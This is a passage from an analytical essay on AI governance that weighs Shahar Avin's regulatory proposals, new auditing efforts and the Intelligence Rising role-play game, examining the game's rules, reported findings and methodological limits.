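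One objection to regulating AI early is that premature rules may burden harmless work and miss the real danger. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to avoid overregulation in the short term while building up their ability to act. Avin also wanted governments to prepare for risks they could not yet describe, so the two views differ mainly on how many binding duties developers should have in the meantime. The speed of AI progress since 2022 supports Avin on the risks of waiting. But a rule designed for the systems of 2022 would have needed several revisions by now, and legislatures rarely work that fast.

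Avin also wanted developers to prove that a system is safe, secure and aligned, meaning that it reliably does what its designers intend, before they may deploy or profit from it. The burden of proof would grow with the system's power. He compared this with medical AI, where startups accept frequent inspections as a normal part of doing business. In *Max Tegmark vs Dean Ball*, a debate hosted by Liron Shapira, the physicist Max Tegmark makes a similar comparison with medicines and aircraft, whose makers must first satisfy independent experts.

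But a trial can test a medicine under roughly the conditions in which patients will take it, because a medicine has a stated use and dose. People use a general-purpose AI model for thousands of tasks its developer never tried. If nobody can verify safety in general, as the 2020 report suggests, a strict demand for proof of safety amounts to a ban. A more workable rule would require evidence about specific dangers, such as the abilities Shevlane and colleagues want developers to test for, and allow some remaining risk.

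Proof also costs money, which favours established companies. If the evidence for one system costs £5 million, it takes up half the budget of a £10 million startup but only 0.05% of the budget of a £10 billion company. Avin thought that heavy regulation helped explain why Europe had no very large technology companies. His sliding scale would protect small firms that build modest systems but do little for those trying to build the most powerful ones, although the price of computing already keeps most such firms out.

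He also proposed fines for harm, so that developers pay costs that would otherwise fall on other people. To have that effect, a fine must make up for the cases nobody detects. If a harm costs society £100 million and the authorities trace one such harm in four, the fine has to be £400 million. A company worth £200 million could not pay it, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions. Fines therefore suit moderate harms that investigators can trace, while the worst harms need rules that apply before deployment.

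Fines might also discourage the incident sharing that the *Science* article recommends, because a company that reports its own failure gives the authorities evidence against itself. A lower fine for prompt disclosure would reduce this problem.

Avin considered computing hardware much easier to regulate than data, because each new chip has to be made in a factory while anyone can copy data almost for free. Brundage and colleagues had made the same point in an appendix on arms control, adding that officials can count, track and inspect chips. But a trained model is itself data, so once somebody steals or publishes it, others can run it on far less hardware than its developer needed to train it. Better methods also let developers achieve the same results with less computing, so a fixed limit on hardware covers fewer dangerous systems over time.

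### Auditing in 2026

In January 2026 Brundage launched AVERI, a non-profit institute for auditing the most advanced AI models. AVERI accepts free use of models from their developers but no cash, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). This partly settles the question of who pays, though a developer could still withdraw the free access. Brundage expects demand for audits to come from insurers and AI companies as well as from regulation.

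*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues for independent certification. It contends that buyers cannot reliably tell which developers to trust or distinguish responsible AI from an imitation, so the market does not reward responsible AI. It also argues that evaluators mostly test models and their outputs in isolation, while people base their trust on their experience of using them. It proposes combining existing checks into a single verifiable signal instead of writing another framework.

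## Intelligence Rising and what role-play can show

In 2017, Avin joined a role-play at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that had only three players and, according to CSER, "did not end well". He later developed similar exercises. In a strategic role-play, people act as governments or companies and make decisions as a scenario unfolds. Armies have long trained officers this way with war games, and businesses and medical schools have borrowed the method. Avin's version became Intelligence Rising, in which teams compete to develop advanced AI over an imagined decade or so.

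In his earlier work on research funding, Avin simulated scientists who followed fixed rules. Role-play games use human players largely because they can surprise the designer, but researchers cannot run such a game a thousand times and average the results, as they can with a simulation.

### Who made the game and who runs it

Avin received a seed grant and recruited collaborators from several universities, mainly Ross Gruetzemacher, now a professor at Wichita State University, and James Fox of Oxford. Remake Labs, the company behind the Remake Podcast, also collaborated on the game. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox reported that they had already tried the game at more than 30 events, with between 3 and 70 participants each. Alexander Saeri, a researcher at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, later joined the three researchers to write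 up what happened in the games.

Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that now runs the game, registered with the Charity Commission in November 2022. Its three trustees, Avin, Peter Glenday and Jessica Bland, are unpaid. In the year to 5 April 2025 the charity took in £306,497, up from about £232,000 the year before, and spent £220,105.

A 2026 documentary has the same title but follows a war game that the AI entrepreneur Marc Warner designed, according to the British Council's page on the film.

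### How a session works

The earliest sessions had hardly any rules. Players chose their own roles and actions, and a facilitator decided what happened. In one game in Cambridge, three players took the roles of the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. Their scenario ended in 2035 with 17.1% unemployment and a population kept fairly content by a universal basic income. A general AI had just been built, and informed sources in the scenario gave it between a 25% and a 75% chance of being safe.

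Free-form games need an expert facilitator and are hard to compare. The designers therefore wrote rules for a more structured version, though they kept the free-form games for large groups and senior decision-makers. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of briefing slides for players, explains the structured game.

The slides assign players to four teams: the United States, China, Google's parent company Alphabet and the Chinese technology company Tencent. The companies change with the industry, and by 2025, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a company team might be OpenAI or DeepSeek. Each team has scores for hard power (military force), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget, and a supply of AI researchers, called "talent". All the teams share a score for global stability.

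A round lasts about half an hour and represents two years. Teams negotiate, then choose two actions each, at least one of them public. They might pass a law, hack a rival or spend money to raise one of their scores. They must also assign all their researchers to basic technologies or to the products and capabilities those technologies make possible.

The basic technologies form a technology tree, in which progress in an earlier technology unlocks later ones. On the sample cards, a general language model gives a team one more unit of talent. It also unlocks a text-completion product, worth a point of budget, and automated propaganda, worth a point of soft power.

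The facilitator settles actions by rolling six-sided dice, and a 5 or 6 counts as a success. In the 2019 design, a research project got one die for each unit of talent. If a project needs only one success, its probability of succeeding with *n* researchers is 1 − (2/3)^*n*, which is 33% for one researcher, 70% for three and 91% for six. Doubling a team of three adds only 21 percentage points, so players have some reason to spread their researchers over several projects.

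A team wins if one of its four scores stays three points above the next highest for a full turn, or if it safely develops a transformative technology. This technology can be artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system about as capable as a person across most tasks, or comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a collection of specialised systems that together can do as much. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if somebody develops such a technology without adequate safety measures. Afterwards the facilitator reveals what the teams did in secret, and the players discuss what surprised them and which rulings they disagreed with.

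In an invented example round, China has 5 points of cyber power and the United States, in second place, has 3. China publicly proposes that all four teams share their safety research, and privately spends part of its budget to raise its cyber power to 6. The Americans publicly welcome the proposal and secretly search their networks for Chinese hackers, but they roll 1 and 4, so they find nothing. Alphabet assigns three researchers to develop a better language model, rolls 2, 3 and 5, and succeeds.

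The facilitator now announces the new model and the popular agreement on safety. China will win if it keeps its lead through the next turn. If the facilitator also mentions odd activity on American networks, the United States might attack China's servers or encourage Alphabet to rush out a risky system. Otherwise, the game may end before the Americans realise that they are losing.

### The case for role-play

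The usual forecasting methods work best when the future resembles the past and one analyst can keep track of the important decisions. Drawing on earlier writers on gaming and forecasting, Avin and his co-authors listed five conditions that favour role-play instead: outcomes depend on how several parties react to one another, nobody knows the full range of options, large organisations may have to work together, big changes are likely, and the decision-makers are in conflict. The development of advanced AI meets all five fairly easily.

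Their best evidence that the method works comes from experiments by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on forecasting decisions in conflicts. Both experts and novices did badly when the researchers asked them to put themselves in another person's position. When people took on the roles and dealt with one another, their group decisions matched the real ones much more often. It is apparently too hard to work out alone how several people with opposing goals will respond to each other's moves.

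These experiments could measure accuracy because the real parties' decisions were known. The outcomes needed to check a game about AI in the 2030s don't exist yet. Such a game also involves many successive decisions over a decade, so an early mistake can make everything after it wrong too.

The other argument is that role-play helps people imagine futures they don't expect. People tend to dismiss predictions that differ from their own, then easily accept the same events once they have happened. In a game, a player has to respond to the unwelcome event. *Science 2030*, an essay Avin co-wrote with Brammer, Vora and colleagues, similarly argues that neither statistical forecasts nor vivid written scenarios force readers to deal with the messiness of human decisions.

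Intelligence Rising encouraged players to make some unlikely moves. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten should be something the player thinks has only a 10% chance of happening. If four teams take two actions each over five rounds, about four of the 40 actions will be this unlikely. If those four are independent, the chance of all of them happening in reality is about 1 in 10,000. The story of any one game is therefore a poor forecast, even if every step in it is believable. Any evidence the games provide about the future must come from patterns that recur across many of them.

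### Patterns across the games

In 2019, Avin and colleagues described early patterns from a small number of structured games. In almost all of them, players kept putting all the resources they could spare into more advanced technology, even when its value was unclear and earlier advances had proved dangerous. Players often had to cooperate on safety for everyone to reach a good outcome. They reached agreements more easily when talks began early or when they saw a common threat, such as a dangerous system nearing completion. The number of research options could also overwhelm players, and some then chose at random. The designers attributed this partly to the rules but suspected that real decision-makers might face the same problem if AI began to speed up AI research.

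The larger study, *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2024), covers 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, so it excludes the 30 or so early events. Brammer and colleagues put total participation in Intelligence Rising at more than 250 people. If most of them played in those 43 games, a typical game had about six players.

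The study draws on the experience of the three lead facilitators. An independent party asked them structured questions about what they had learned, including which insights decision-makers most needed to hear about the next ten years of AI.

They reported that a race between the technology companies usually develops in the games. Companies stress safety when they talk to governments but often give it low priority internally. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system, and the designers have grown more worried about this over time. Disinformation, bias and other harms appear well before the most powerful systems do. The games also end in very different ways, and Gruetzemacher told Axios that the race is especially sensitive to who holds power in the United States.

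The method has since spread to other subjects. Google DeepMind and outside partners designed a game called Science 2030 to explore how AI may change science and society. The game's world includes research funders, which Avin wrote about in his doctorate. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* advertises a session at which DeepMind, Technology Strategy Roleplay and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency present the game. DeepMind's involvement gives the designers access to people who build advanced AI. It also means Technology Strategy Roleplay works with a part of Alphabet, one of the companies whose conduct Intelligence Rising portrays.

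Other organisations also run exercises. In April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology held a crisis simulation in Washington on AI and national security, which it describes in *Responding to the Unknown*. Finding the same patterns in games by unconnected designers would be much better evidence than another 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising.

### Evidence about behaviour, or a way to teach

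Losing teams sometimes attack, but the choice of players is one reason to doubt that real states would do the same. According to the briefing slides, players are invited for their background in developing or regulating AI. They understand the technology, but few have run a country or a large company, and Avin and colleagues found that many knew little about what technology executives do. A good facilitator can fill some of these gaps, and experiments by Green and colleagues suggest that interaction between the roles matters more than expertise. But a player who orders an attack doesn't face a president's risk of causing deaths and starting a war, only the loss of a few points. The games are therefore probably a less reliable guide to the use of force than to bargaining, where the player's situation is closer to the real one.

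Facilitators also influence the results, as the invented round showed. Avin and colleagues acknowledged that outcomes in the free-form games depended heavily on the facilitator's view of the world. They tried to correct for this by keeping up with research and inviting players to challenge rulings in the debrief, and the later rules use dice to decide more of the outcomes. Still, the people who ran the games had also helped design them, and they then supplied the observations for the 2025 study. Even an independent questioner who avoids leading questions can't recover anything the facilitators failed to notice.

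The most serious problem is that the rules partly determine the usual result, which is a race. The briefing slides list ways for one team to win and ways for everyone to lose, but no way for everyone to win together. Teams can't leave their researchers idle, so nobody can simply stop. The designers also made talent scarce, partly to create tension between the players.

According to CSER, the designers added victory conditions only after they had written the first structured rules. Players in 2019 were already pushing ahead with risky technology, so the prize for winning can't fully explain why teams race. Scarce talent and the instruction to pursue a role's goals may still explain much of the racing. Agreements between teams are more informative than races, because players reach them even though the rules offer no shared victory. The designers could learn more by adding a cooperative way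 to win, giving it to half the groups and comparing how often each half races.

More games under the same rules would not solve this problem. If an outcome never occurred in the 43 games, a standard statistical estimate would put its rate, with 95% confidence, below about 7% in further games with similar players and the same rules. That estimate would not measure how often the outcome would happen in the world.

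The designers also sped up technological progress in the game, partly because they could not stage a realistic role-play set in the politics of 2050 or 2100. They remind players of this faster pace in every debrief. AI has advanced so quickly since 2019 that the speed-up looks like a smaller distortion now than it did then. The designers admit that the focus on presidents and chief executives remains a limitation, because people without much power appear mainly as statistics in the facilitator's updates.

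One of the game's stated aims is to make radically transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible to officials, company staff and students. That is reasonable for teachers who think their audience underestimates a danger. But if players leave more worried, their worry isn't independent evidence that the danger is real, because the designers wrote the danger into the scenario.

The case for the game as a teaching tool is stronger. The charity's official purpose is to educate the public, particularly current and future decision-makers, with research in a supporting role. According to an essay in Military Strategy Magazine, war games are valuable to civilians mainly because players have to think critically and make choices they would seldom face elsewhere. A single session can also reveal an overlooked option or a flaw in a plan. If one team finds a way to cheat on an agreement, negotiators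 can close the loophole without knowing how likely a real government is to use it.

Even the teaching value needs better evidence. Most players in the early games said they would like to play again, which shows they enjoyed themselves but not that they learned to make better decisions. CSER says the organisers survey participants before and after each exercise. A more demanding test would have some officials play while others spent the same four hours discussing a written briefing, then give both groups an unfamiliar crisis a few months later.
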